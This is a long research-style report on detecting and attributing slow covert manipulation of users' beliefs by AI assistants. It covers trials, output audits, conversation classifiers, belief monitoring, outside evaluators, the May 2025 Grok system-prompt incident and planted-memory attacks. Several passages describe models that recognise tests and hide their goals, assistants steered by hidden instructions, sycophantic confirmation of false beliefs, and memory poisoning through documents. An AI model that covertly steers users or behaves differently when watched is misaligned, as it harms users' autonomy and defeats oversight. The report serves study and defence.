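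In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, four models read each transcript and the person's first rating, then predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the manipulation detectors did. Even the best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation and was off by 14 points on average. Some of its success may have come from the first rating alone, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to rise. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores noticeably helped only one model.

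For slow manipulation, a simulator's average error matters more than its errors in individual predictions, because the average error does not cancel out over many users. GPT-4o predicted changes that were 1.3 points too low on average, and Llama-3.1-70B predicted changes that were 2.8 points too high. Either error is much larger than the effect of a single passing remark. If a simulator's predictions were 1.3 points too low in every session, the accumulated error would exceed the full range of the scale after a hundred sessions.

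The predictions were generally most accurate when the assistant used personal details to pursue a harmful aim, and least accurate when it used them to pursue a good one. The paper suggests that open, forceful persuasion is easier to predict than subtle persuasion. If so, simulated users are least reliable for predicting the kind of influence that slow manipulation involves.

Mitchell and colleagues report that most user simulators cover only a few sessions, and that longer runs tend to become unrealistic because a person's life can develop in so many ways. The model playing the user has to invent events such as losing a job or having a child, then stay consistent with them. It may also fall back on stereotypes when it plays someone of a given age or background.

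*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30-turn conversations between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One copy played each of 3,309 personas created from survey data, and the other was told to make that persona's beliefs more extreme. Every five turns, the persona answered questions such as how much money it would give to its cause. When the second copy targeted a belief that already mattered to the persona, most measures rose sharply at first, then levelled off or fell.

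That curve comes from a study of how models influence each other, so it does not show that influence soon reaches a ceiling in people. Thirty turns in one conversation are also a poor substitute for a hundred conversations over two years. To check whether the numbers had merely drifted or the persona was agreeing to please, the researchers also asked about a related belief, which rose with the target, and an unrelated one, which stayed fairly stable. This counts against simple drift.

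Any long simulation needs a control run, in which the same persona talks to a neutral assistant for equally long. Subtracting the persona's drift in the control run from its drift in the test run removes some of the error. Using one model for both the user and the assistant, as in the study by Seckin and colleagues, can still contaminate the results, because the two may share tendencies and blind spots.

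Simulation is more useful for studying what the assistant does than what people come to believe, though it can also mispredict the assistant's behaviour. Before their trial, Velez and his colleagues gave the assistant the hidden instruction and replayed real opening messages to it. It raised a basic income in 23 to 30 per cent of these conversations, compared with about 3.4 per cent in the trial. The replayed messages came from weeks when participants were doing paid tasks, including economic research, which may explain part of the gap. A designer who relied on the replays would have overestimated people's exposure by a factor of about eight.

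### Could a model recognise the test?

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any of these evaluations. Simulated users are probably the easiest to spot, because they may write too neatly and never forget what they said last month. A panel of real people is harder to recognise, since most of their messages are ordinary requests, but the researchers' instructions can reveal the test. In the social media side test, the hidden instruction began with "STUDY CONDITION". A holdout gives the model the fewest clues, because it consists of ordinary use by ordinary customers.

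How much it matters that a model recognizes it is being studied depends on whether its attempts to influence people come from a hidden instruction or its own goals. When researchers test a hidden instruction, they are measuring its effect on people, and a model that suspects a study but follows the instruction anyway still influences them. Recognition could ruin a search for the model's own goals, because a model hiding those goals would behave differently while it thought it was being watched.

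Researchers can test whether the model can tell a trial from normal use by mixing transcripts from both, removing the hidden instructions, and asking the model which ones came from the trial. If it does no better than chance, it probably isn't picking up clues from the messages. If it does better, they can remove the clues it mentions and try again. The model might also give wrong answers even when it can tell the transcripts apart, so the test is more convincing when the model's replies to matched requests are the same in both settings.

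### Consent and debriefing

Researchers studying covert influence cannot tell participants exactly what they are testing, because the influence would no longer be covert. They can still obtain consent to the general risk, as Velez's team did by warning participants about persuasive information. Review boards at Yale and Columbia classed that trial as exempt. The team also set up alerts for sensitive or unsafe exchanges, and in the side test they told the assistant to stop praising social media if a user seemed distressed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* went through ethics review as a study involving authorised deception. It avoided dangerous subjects and revealed the assistant's hidden aim at the end of the session.

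Asking for consent only once is harder to justify for a two-year study than for a single conversation. For long studies, Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", which lets people revise their choices along the way. Reminding participants that they can do this might make them more suspicious of the assistant, so both groups should receive the same reminders at the same time.

Debriefing participants on the last day of the study prevents researchers from measuring how long the effect lasts afterward. If researchers wait, participants hold a planted opinion for longer and may vote or spend money because of it. The safest compromise is to choose a subject on which either opinion is reasonable and little depends on which one participants hold, and to set the debriefing date in advance.

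Debriefing also has to change. Costello and colleagues undid a misleading conversation by correcting its false claims within minutes. After two years, however, a participant may have received a hundred remarks, most of them true, and people tend to misremember what they used to think. Researchers should show each person their own baseline answers, the remarks they received, and the best arguments on the other side.

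Good statistics also make a trial more ethical by reducing the number of people researchers have to mislead. To detect an effect of 0.05 SD, they have to mislead about 4,700 people if r = 0.5, but about 1,200 if r = 0.9.

### A worked two-year protocol

The following trial would test whether covert remarks accumulate. Its subject is the four-day working week, which has reasonable arguments on both sides and fits naturally into conversations about jobs and schedules. Researchers randomly assign participants to three equal groups:

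- The **control group** uses an ordinary assistant throughout.
- The **two-year group** uses an assistant with a hidden instruction to favour a four-day week, in one or two accurate sentences, whenever the conversation offers an opening.
- The **six-month group** has the same instruction for 26 weeks, then the ordinary assistant.

By the formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 SD at the end of the trial requires 800 people per group if r = 0.7, a cautious guess for two years. If 60 per cent stay to the end, the trial needs to start with about 1,330 per group, or 4,000 in all, which is only about a quarter more than Velez's team randomised.

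| Time | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Two months before | Obtain consent, give everyone the ordinary assistant, and measure opinions three times with a five-question index placed among questions on other policies |
| Month 0 | Register the analysis and predictions publicly, then randomise |
| Month 1 | Count how often the remarks appear in real conversations |
| Every three months | Survey everyone, including people who have stopped using the assistant, and ask which other AI systems they use |
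| Month 6 | Remove the instruction from the six-month group |
| Month 12 | Renew consent, while an independent committee checks for harm and can stop the trial |
| Month 24 | Take the main measurement and remove the instruction from the two-year group |
| Month 30 | Take the last measurement, then debrief everyone |

When the underlying model changes, all three groups switch on the same day. The researchers also send each version a fixed set of questions to confirm that the instruction still works. This is a small-scale version of the continuous checks that companies can run after release.

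Twelve surveys would cost at most $480,000 at $10 each, the rate the eight-week trial paid for its final survey. Paying participants $4 for every active week, as that trial did, could add as much as $1.7 million and make their use of the assistant less natural. Free access to a good assistant is a better incentive, although the researchers would have to cover its running costs.

The researchers should write down in advance what each theory predicts. If the remarks appear about once a week and each adds 0.005 SD, the shifts at month 24 would be:

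| Weekly decay | Two-year group (SD) | Six-month group (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A trial of this size would almost certainly detect a shift of 0.52 or 0.22 SD, would usually detect 0.13 SD, and would probably miss 0.05 SD. If it found no difference between the two-year group and the control group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would still allow a shift of up to 0.07 SD, but the result would rule out the two more worrying rows of the table for this subject.

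The count in month 1 matters because these predictions are based on one remark a week. In the eight-week trial, users saw one about every four weeks. At that rate, an effect that never faded would reach only about 0.13 SD in two years, and one that faded by 2 per cent a week would reach less than half that. If the count is that low, the researchers would have to recruit more people or choose a subject that comes up more often.

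The protocol tests an instruction that the researchers wrote. If training had already slanted the model towards a four-day week, all three groups would receive that slant equally, and comparing them would not reveal it.

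## Monitoring deployed systems for gradual influence

Monitoring after release can catch influence that a trial misses, including influence from instructions that operators add later. Monitors can track the assistant's answers, its conversations with users, and the users' beliefs.

### Auditing the answers

In an output audit, auditors send an assistant the same questions every week or month and compare the answers. They can do this through ordinary accounts, without the company's help. They should test the product that the public uses, because an operator's hidden instruction affects only that operator's product.

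Some slants are obvious from one reply, as when Grok brought up South Africa in response to a question about baseball. Selective emphasis is harder to see. Auditors can list the main findings that a balanced answer might mention, such as five in favour of a basic income and five against. They can then ask about the policy many times, because a language model's replies vary by chance, and record which findings appear.

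Suppose a finding about the policy's cost appears in 60 per cent of replies in January and 45 per cent in June. If the auditors collected 200 replies each month, the drop is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. If they collected 20, it is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

A real change can still have an innocent cause, such as new research or a routine model update. Auditors can check by asking other companies' assistants the same questions. If all of them stopped mentioning the cost at about the same time, new research is more likely to be the cause than a hidden instruction. Comparing companies can also expose a slant that was present before the first audit, which a comparison over time would miss. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share a slant.

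Auditors should also give their accounts different ages, jobs and political views, and analyse each profile separately. For example, the assistant that Velez and colleagues built argued against each user's existing view, so much of the slant would have cancelled out in an average over all users.

Audits work worst when the persuasion depends on a user's history. An assistant might promote the policy only to people who have mentioned debts, or only after months of learning which arguments they respond to. An audit using new accounts would miss this because they have no such history. The number of queries needed also grows quickly with the number of user traits tested. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 profiles, and asking each of 50 questions 20 times from every profile takes about a million queries. Auditors could build up histories with simulated users, which may behave unrealistically, or,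 with permission, send the questions from volunteers' accounts. The volunteers' histories would be real, but the test questions might become part of them and affect later replies.

A company that wanted to hide its influence could also try to detect the audit. Auditors can keep their questions secret and reword them, but the company receives every message and may notice when new accounts keep asking about the same policy.

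### Reading conversations across sessions

The company's logs contain the conversation histories that outside auditors lack. To search them for slow manipulation, analysts could have a language model read each conversation and record whether the assistant raised a subject and which side it favoured. They would then total these records over months, for each user and for all users together.

If an assistant is equally likely to favour either side each time it remarks on a basic income, there is about a 1 in 5,000 chance that at least 18 of its 20 remarks to a user will support the policy. That count would be suspicious for a single user chosen in advance, but among a million users with 20 remarks each, about 200 would show the pattern by luck. Some people also hear more about a policy's benefits because they mainly ask about them. Analysts therefore learn more by pooling many users and comparing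 the assistant's remarks with the same model's replies to the same messages without the operator's instruction.

No published study has yet done this over months, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) individually classified 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

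A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Software then grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's messages.

| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
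| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

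Most of what the classifiers found was not slow manipulation. The assistant most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophancy, for example by confirming a user's suspicion that relatives and officials were conspiring against them. Users often asked for this confirmation and built on it later in the conversation. The classifiers would probably have given a low rating to a passing remark in favour of basic income, because the remark is accurate and the bias appears only across many conversations.

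The study shows that companies cannot rely on complaints. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, perhaps because many said they regretted it.

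The classifiers' accuracy is hard to judge from the published figures. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The screening model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

Sharma and colleagues assessed each conversation separately, which is the main limitation of their study for detecting slow manipulation. Privacy rules prevented them from following users over time, and they acknowledge that some conclusions need context from several conversations. They did find that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they used conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The kinds of people who leave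 ratings may have changed over that year.

### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is manipulative. A detector catches 90 per cent of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99 per cent of the others (its specificity). In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

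| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not manipulative | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9 per cent) are correct, so reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged conversations, many of them private, to find one that was manipulative.

Running a second detector of the same quality on the flagged conversations would leave 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so about 45 per cent would be correct. These figures assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but two language models reading the same sentence may well misjudge it for the same reason.

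The detector's flags are more reliable in products where manipulation is common. If one in thirty conversations in a product is manipulative, roughly the rate at which the assistant in the eight-week experiment mentioned basic income, 76 per cent of the same detector's flags will be correct. The share of conversations it flags will rise from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. A company that hosts thousands of products could track the flag rate in each one and investigate sudden rises, without treating any single flag as proof. These figures assume that the detector catches 90 per cent of manipulative conversations, which is optimistic for slow manipulation because its individual steps look ordinary.

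### Warnings during a conversation

A company could also warn users when it suspects manipulation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. A hidden instruction told the chatbot to steer each person towards a harmful aim, such as making high-risk financial decisions. After the third reply, 238 randomly chosen participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. They then saw tags under its replies naming the type of pressure it was using, and could open an explanation or a summary of the whole conversation.

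Unwarned participants moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while warned participants moved 3.3 points. The warned group also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.30. Yet they seldom confronted the chatbot. About 40 per cent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged its motives, so many people may have discounted the advice without saying so.

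Before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic and hidden aim it was about to use, and the warnings drew on that record, which no real product would have. Smith and colleagues also tried a language model that had only the text of the conversation, and its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored between 0.010 and 0.106, while the annotators scored only 0.352 to 0.486 with each other. The 78 per cent reduction is therefore closer to what warnings could achieve with a near-perfect detector than to what a company could offer now.

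Some of the benefit may also have come from general suspicion, since the experiment had no group that saw only the opening notice. The experiment also did not test warnings on an honest chatbot. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were manipulative, most warnings would appear in honest conversations, where they could make people distrust good advice or learn to ignore the warnings. Smith and colleagues recognise that repeated warnings may lose their effect, but their experiment lasted only one session.

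Slow manipulation might not trigger these warnings. The tags covered 17 tactics, such as flattery and false scarcity, and an accurate remark at the end of a mortgage answer may use none of them. A summary covering months of use would suit the problem better. It could show a user, for example, that the assistant had raised basic income in 14 conversations and favoured it every time. This only requires counting the subjects raised and the sides taken, so nobody has to decide whether any one remark is manipulative.

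### Adding up small shifts in belief

Neither audits nor log analysis can establish whether users have changed their minds. Software can estimate a person's attitudes from their messages, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are weak approximations, and most people seldom tell an assistant what they think about a given policy. Regular surveys measure attitudes more directly.

The difficulty is that a single survey is too noisy to reveal a small shift. Velez and colleagues had between 2,328 and 2,668 respondents in each weekly survey, and the standard errors were still 0.017 to 0.020 SD. A lasting shift of 0.02 SD would be hard to distinguish from chance in any one week. The cumulative-sum test, a method from industrial quality control, adds up the evidence from successive weeks:

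Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the shift measured in week t, preferably relative to a comparison group such as a holdout, so that news affecting everyone does not count. Sₜ is the running total, which starts at zero. Each week the analysts subtract a small allowance, k, so that random variation does not build up. The total cannot fall below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period could offset a later shift. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold, h. A second total with the signs reversed can catch shifts in the other direction.

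A common choice is to set k to half the shift worth catching and h to five standard errors. For a shift of 0.02 SD and a standard error of 0.02 SD, k is 0.01 and h is 0.10. The following invented readings average about 0.02 SD:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured shift (SD) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
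| Running total | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The total passes 0.10 in week 10, although no single reading reaches 0.06 SD (three standard errors). On average, the test takes about 10 weeks to detect a lasting shift of this size and gives a false alarm about once every 18 years. A rule triggered by a single reading above 0.06 SD would take about 44 weeks on average and give slightly more false alarms. The seven weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment would probably have ended before either method detected a shift of 0.02 SD.

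These figures assume that each week's error is independent of the last. Surveying the same people every week breaks this assumption, so analysts should set the threshold using data from a period or group without the suspected influence.

Analysts also have to know which beliefs to ask about. If they track 100 subjects because they cannot guess which one an operator will choose, they will get a false alarm about every nine weeks. Raising the threshold to about 0.19 SD would bring the rate back to one false alarm in 18 years across all the subjects, but detecting a real shift would then take about 20 weeks, nearly twice as long.

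### Keeping the baseline fixed

The choice of baseline can hide even a large change. Suppose users' opinions drift by 0.01 SD a week, and analysts update the baseline every four weeks to keep it current. They will never measure a shift of more than 0.04 SD, because each update resets the measured shift to zero. Against a frozen baseline, measured once and never updated, the shift after a year is 52 × 0.01, or 0.52 SD. The cumulative-sum test fails in the same way if analysts restart the running total with each new baseline, because the total climbs only to 0.06 every four weeks and never reaches 0.10.

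Companies can miss gradual changes in their models as well as in their users. A developer might approve an update if its answers on a policy are no more than three points more favourable than the previous version's. Six updates of two points each would all pass, although together they would make the assistant 12 points more favourable. Comparing each update with the first version as well as the previous one would reveal the total change.

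A frozen baseline must be accurate because any error carries into every later comparison. If it is 0.01 SD too low, every later reading will be 0.01 SD too high, which cancels the allowance k in the example. The average wait for a false alarm then falls from 18 years to about 38 weeks. A single survey with a standard error of 0.02 SD would be at least 0.01 SD too low about three times in ten, so analysts should average several surveys before freezing the baseline.

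An old baseline also becomes less relevant as people join and leave. Analysts can compare each person's answers with their own first answers instead of comparing yearly averages across all users. But someone who joins after two years with another assistant may already have picked up its slant, and a baseline taken when they join won't show that.

### Who holds the data

Detecting slow manipulation requires keeping records about the same people for years. A record of how someone's political opinions respond to different arguments would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate that person. Mitchell and colleagues raise concerns about privacy and surveillance even in research trials, where participants have volunteered.

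A company could reduce the privacy risk by keeping only a few details from each conversation, such as the subject and the side the assistant favoured, and deleting the text. Investigators could then track those details for years, but they could not check suspected errors against the original text or search for a subject that was never recorded. Users could also export their own conversations and have another company's model analyse them, although this would expose them to a second company.

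Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data on how people use AI. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic collected the data with a privacy-preserving tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. The same arrangement could support a study of slow manipulation if the company linked each user's conversations before aggregating them. But outsiders would have to trust the company to run the analysis properly, which is a serious weakness if the company is suspected of manipulation.

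In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began admitting outside assessors, whose work mostly concerns the models themselves rather than their effects on users. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The stated purpose is to let outsiders report on the risks of building the models. This could include manipulation but does not single it out. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consultancy Accenture's work with the company includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards.

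Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information. These include customer data, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article by Сизов (2026) for a Ukrainian news site. Removing customer data is a sensible protection for users. METR may still be able to publish totals, but the restriction could limit the evidence it can show for a claim about how Claude influences people.

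OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November as the assessors who will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. None of the pilot's four areas of study concerns influence on users.

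Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the remit closest to this subject. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce will have access to a few models, including their written reasoning, and to many transcripts from training and evaluation. The listed access does not include conversations with real users, so the team could learn whether OpenAI tests for gradual manipulation but not whether users have experienced it.

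OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce further access. Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

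Both sides plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms. To cover slow manipulation, Transluce would need permission to run an agreed analysis on real users' conversations, linked over months, though it would not necessarily need to read them. No rule or custom yet entitles an assessor to such access. In its announcement about Accenture, Anthropic noted that there are still no standards for what information embedded evaluators should see.

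## Attributing a change in belief to an AI system and to whoever directed it

Suppose monitoring shows that people who use a particular assistant have become more favourable to a basic income. Anyone who wants to hold the company accountable must then show that the assistant caused the change, identify which part of the system influenced users, and establish who is responsible for that influence.

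Showing that an assistant changed people's beliefs, finding the source of its slant and deciding who is responsible require different evidence. To prove cause, investigators have to estimate what the same people would have believed without the assistant. To find the source, they have to test the system, for example by removing its instructions to see whether the slant goes away. Responsibility depends on what people knew and decided, so establishing it usually requires emails, access logs or payment records.

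### Did the assistant cause the change?

News and changes in people's own lives, such as losing a job, could have caused the shift without any influence from the assistant. People may also choose an assistant whose answers suit them, in which case its users would favour the policy even if the assistant had never influenced them.

Random assignment deals with all of these, but investigators often start after the company has given everyone the same assistant. They can then look for a natural experiment, in which something other than users' own choices determined who received the influence and when.

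A staggered release can provide a comparison group. Suppose a company releases a new version in Canada in March and in Australia in September. Between February and August, support for a basic income rises from 40 to 45 per cent among its Canadian users and from 41 to 44 per cent among its Australian users. The estimated effect of the new version is the difference between the two rises, or two percentage points. This assumes that opinion in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, which might not hold if Canada had an election during that period. The September release offers a check, because support among Australian users should then begin to catch up if the new version caused the difference.

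If the company changes its model for everyone on the same day, investigators can only compare opinion before and after. A jump in the following week would be hard to explain in any other way, but slow manipulation would only make opinion rise a little faster. At 0.005 SD a week without fading, the shift after three months would be about 0.065 SD, and by then many other events could have affected opinion. Publicity about the release could also affect it, since reports about a more capable model might make people fear for their jobs and support a basic income even if they never use the model. Investigators can check for this by surveying people who don't use the assistant, and by asking users about policies it has no reason to promote.

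Even a sound estimate describes a group. Suppose that 40 people in 100 would support the policy anyway and the assistant raises this to 41. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of about this size in a hypothetical vote for covert remarks. If the assistant turned nobody against the policy, it made the difference for one supporter in 41, so the chance that it accounts for any particular supporter's view is only about 2 per cent. Velez and colleagues' open conversation shifted the vote by 21 points, which would make the chance 21 in 61, or about 34 per cent. A regulator could therefore show that a company had shifted opinion among a million users without being able to identify any particular user whose mind it had changed.

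### ChatGPT's favourite words in spoken English

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was a very large natural experiment. The chatbot had more than 100 million users within two months, and its early versions used certain words unusually often, most famously "delve". *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether people had started using these words in unscripted speech. Written text could not show whether people had adopted the words themselves, because a writer can paste in ChatGPT's output.

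The researchers had GPT models rewrite thousands of human texts and measured which words became more common. They then transcribed podcasts, used software to discard scripted ones, and kept 824,634 episodes. The data now run to April 2026. For each word, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release and that ChatGPT does not use unusually often. The mixture estimates how often people would have said the word if ChatGPT had never been released. They left out the closest synonyms because ChatGPT might have affected those too.

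Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above its synthetic control, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 22 to 63. The increase was 32 per cent in education podcasts, 31 per cent in business and 9 per cent in a general sample, while the share fell slightly in sports podcasts. This pattern is consistent with ChatGPT being the cause, because people who talk about science and technology probably read its output earliest and most often. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though the evidence was firm for only 13 of them.

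ChatGPT might have picked up words that were already spreading. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which compared speech before and after 2022, found a similar convergence but acknowledges that it has no counterfactual and so cannot definitively attribute the change to language models. Yakura and colleagues tested whether the words were already spreading by repeating their analysis with false release dates. For 28 earlier dates whose 18-month follow-up ended before ChatGPT existed, the words ChatGPT favours showed almost no acceleration. The acceleration appeared only once the follow-up period reached the real launch. This is good evidence against an existing trend, although ChatGPT could have affected some of the words in the synthetic controls.

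Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the synthetic control, by 15 per cent in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent in the general sample. By then the word had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models were using it less. Both happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say which contributed more to the decline. Less notorious words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their controls.

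A separate experiment tested whether people adopt a chatbot's words just from talking to it. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

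Together, the podcasts and the experiment are strong evidence that ChatGPT changed how people speak. The researchers could not tell which speakers it changed, because they did not know who used ChatGPT, and a podcaster may have picked up "delve" from a colleague. The podcast analysis also depended on a period of about 18 months when one company's models dominated. Yakura and colleagues say that attribution has become more complex now that people use many models.

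The result is harder to extend to beliefs. A speaker loses nothing by choosing "delve" over "explore" and contradicts nothing they already think, whereas people have reasons to resist a new opinion about tax. Changes in word use are also much easier to trace than changes in belief, because podcasts provide a month-by-month record of the words people use.

### Which part of the system produced the push?

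Investigators can look for the source by changing one part of the system at a time.

| Possible source | Where the slant would appear | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | In one product, from the moment someone edited the prompt | Running the same model without the prompt |
| Training | In every product built on that version of the model | Going back to an earlier version |
| Planted web content | In answers that draw on a web search | Turning off search or blocking the pages |
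| Planted memory | In accounts that hold the planted note | Deleting the note |
| A goal of the model's own | Across products and accounts, perhaps only when the model does not suspect a test | Possibly nothing short of retraining |

Outsiders can often turn off search or delete a stored note, but usually only the company can run the product without its prompt. The sources of a slant can also overlap. If a developer trains a model on planted web pages, the slant will remain when search is off and will look like an ordinary result of training. A goal of the model's own is especially hard to prove, because investigators first have to rule out every other source in the table.

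### The Grok episode of May 2025

At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok did so even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics.

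When users asked Grok for an explanation, it replied to one that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. But eWeek reported that Grok replied to CNBC that it had not been programmed to promote any such idea. A chatbot's account of its instructions may be accurate or a plausible invention, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

xAI gave its own explanation late on 15 May. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies, and said that whoever made the change had got round its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Meanwhile, Grok had begun deleting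 the controversial replies, which also removed evidence from public view.

The evidence that the prompt was the source is strong. The behaviour started suddenly, concerned a single subject, appeared in unrelated conversations and ended within hours. This pattern fits an edit to the prompt better than a change in training. But the details came from xAI's own investigation.

It remained unclear who was responsible. xAI's claim that the change was "unauthorized" means that the company denies approving it, but does not identify who made it or why. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had previously accused the country's leaders of promoting the killing of white people. This gave observers a reason to ask whether he was involved, but it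 is not evidence that he was. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). If both explanations are true, the company had failed to secure its prompts after a clear warning.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another Grok scandal, in July. xAI removed a directive from the prompt, and Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. He also pointed to the unfiltered online text in the training data of such models. On that account, the prompt and the training were both necessary. Investigators could test this by giving the same prompt to another company's model. If that model did not produce toxic content, the prompt alone would not explain the result.

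A patient operator would leave fewer clues than there were in the Grok case. An instruction to mention a basic income once in a relevant conversation could be in the system prompt from the product's first day, so nobody would see a sudden change. Publishing the prompt would expose the instruction, but only if the company published the version it actually ran.

### Planted memories

An assistant with long-term memory can pick up a bias from a document. For example, it might read a web page for a user and store a note that the user likes to hear about the benefits of a basic income. Months later, the note could slant every conversation about money, even though the page had disappeared. A provenance record, which lists the source of each stored item, would let investigators trace the note to the page.

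*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested such records with six current models acting as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. The documents the models read included planted items, such as a false payment address, and 1 to 40 sessions later the models received a request that depended on the same information. Without protection, planted items caused a wrong action in 2 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the models could see a label marking an item as coming from outside, the rate fell to 1 per cent or less for four of them, but only to 15 and 67 per cent for the other two. When the software also stopped the models from acting on untrusted items, planted items caused wrong actions only if the simulated user approved them by mistake.

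The most useful finding for attribution is that when a system tidies its memory by merging unlabeled notes on the same subject, the merged note looks new, and nobody can tell what the user said from what a document said. Motwani cites other research that calls this "provenance laundering" because it can make a stranger's text appear to be part of the user's history. With labels, the merged note listed its sources but took the lowest trust level among them, so the assistant also began to distrust things the user had really said.

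The labelled notes from outside expired after 20 sessions. This is a sensible protection, but someone investigating two years of influence would need a log that is kept longer than the notes. Motwani's tests also used simple planted texts and involved payments and data, where a wrong action is easy to recognise. A note that slants advice might influence users without ever triggering an action that the software could block.

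### Audits for hidden objectives

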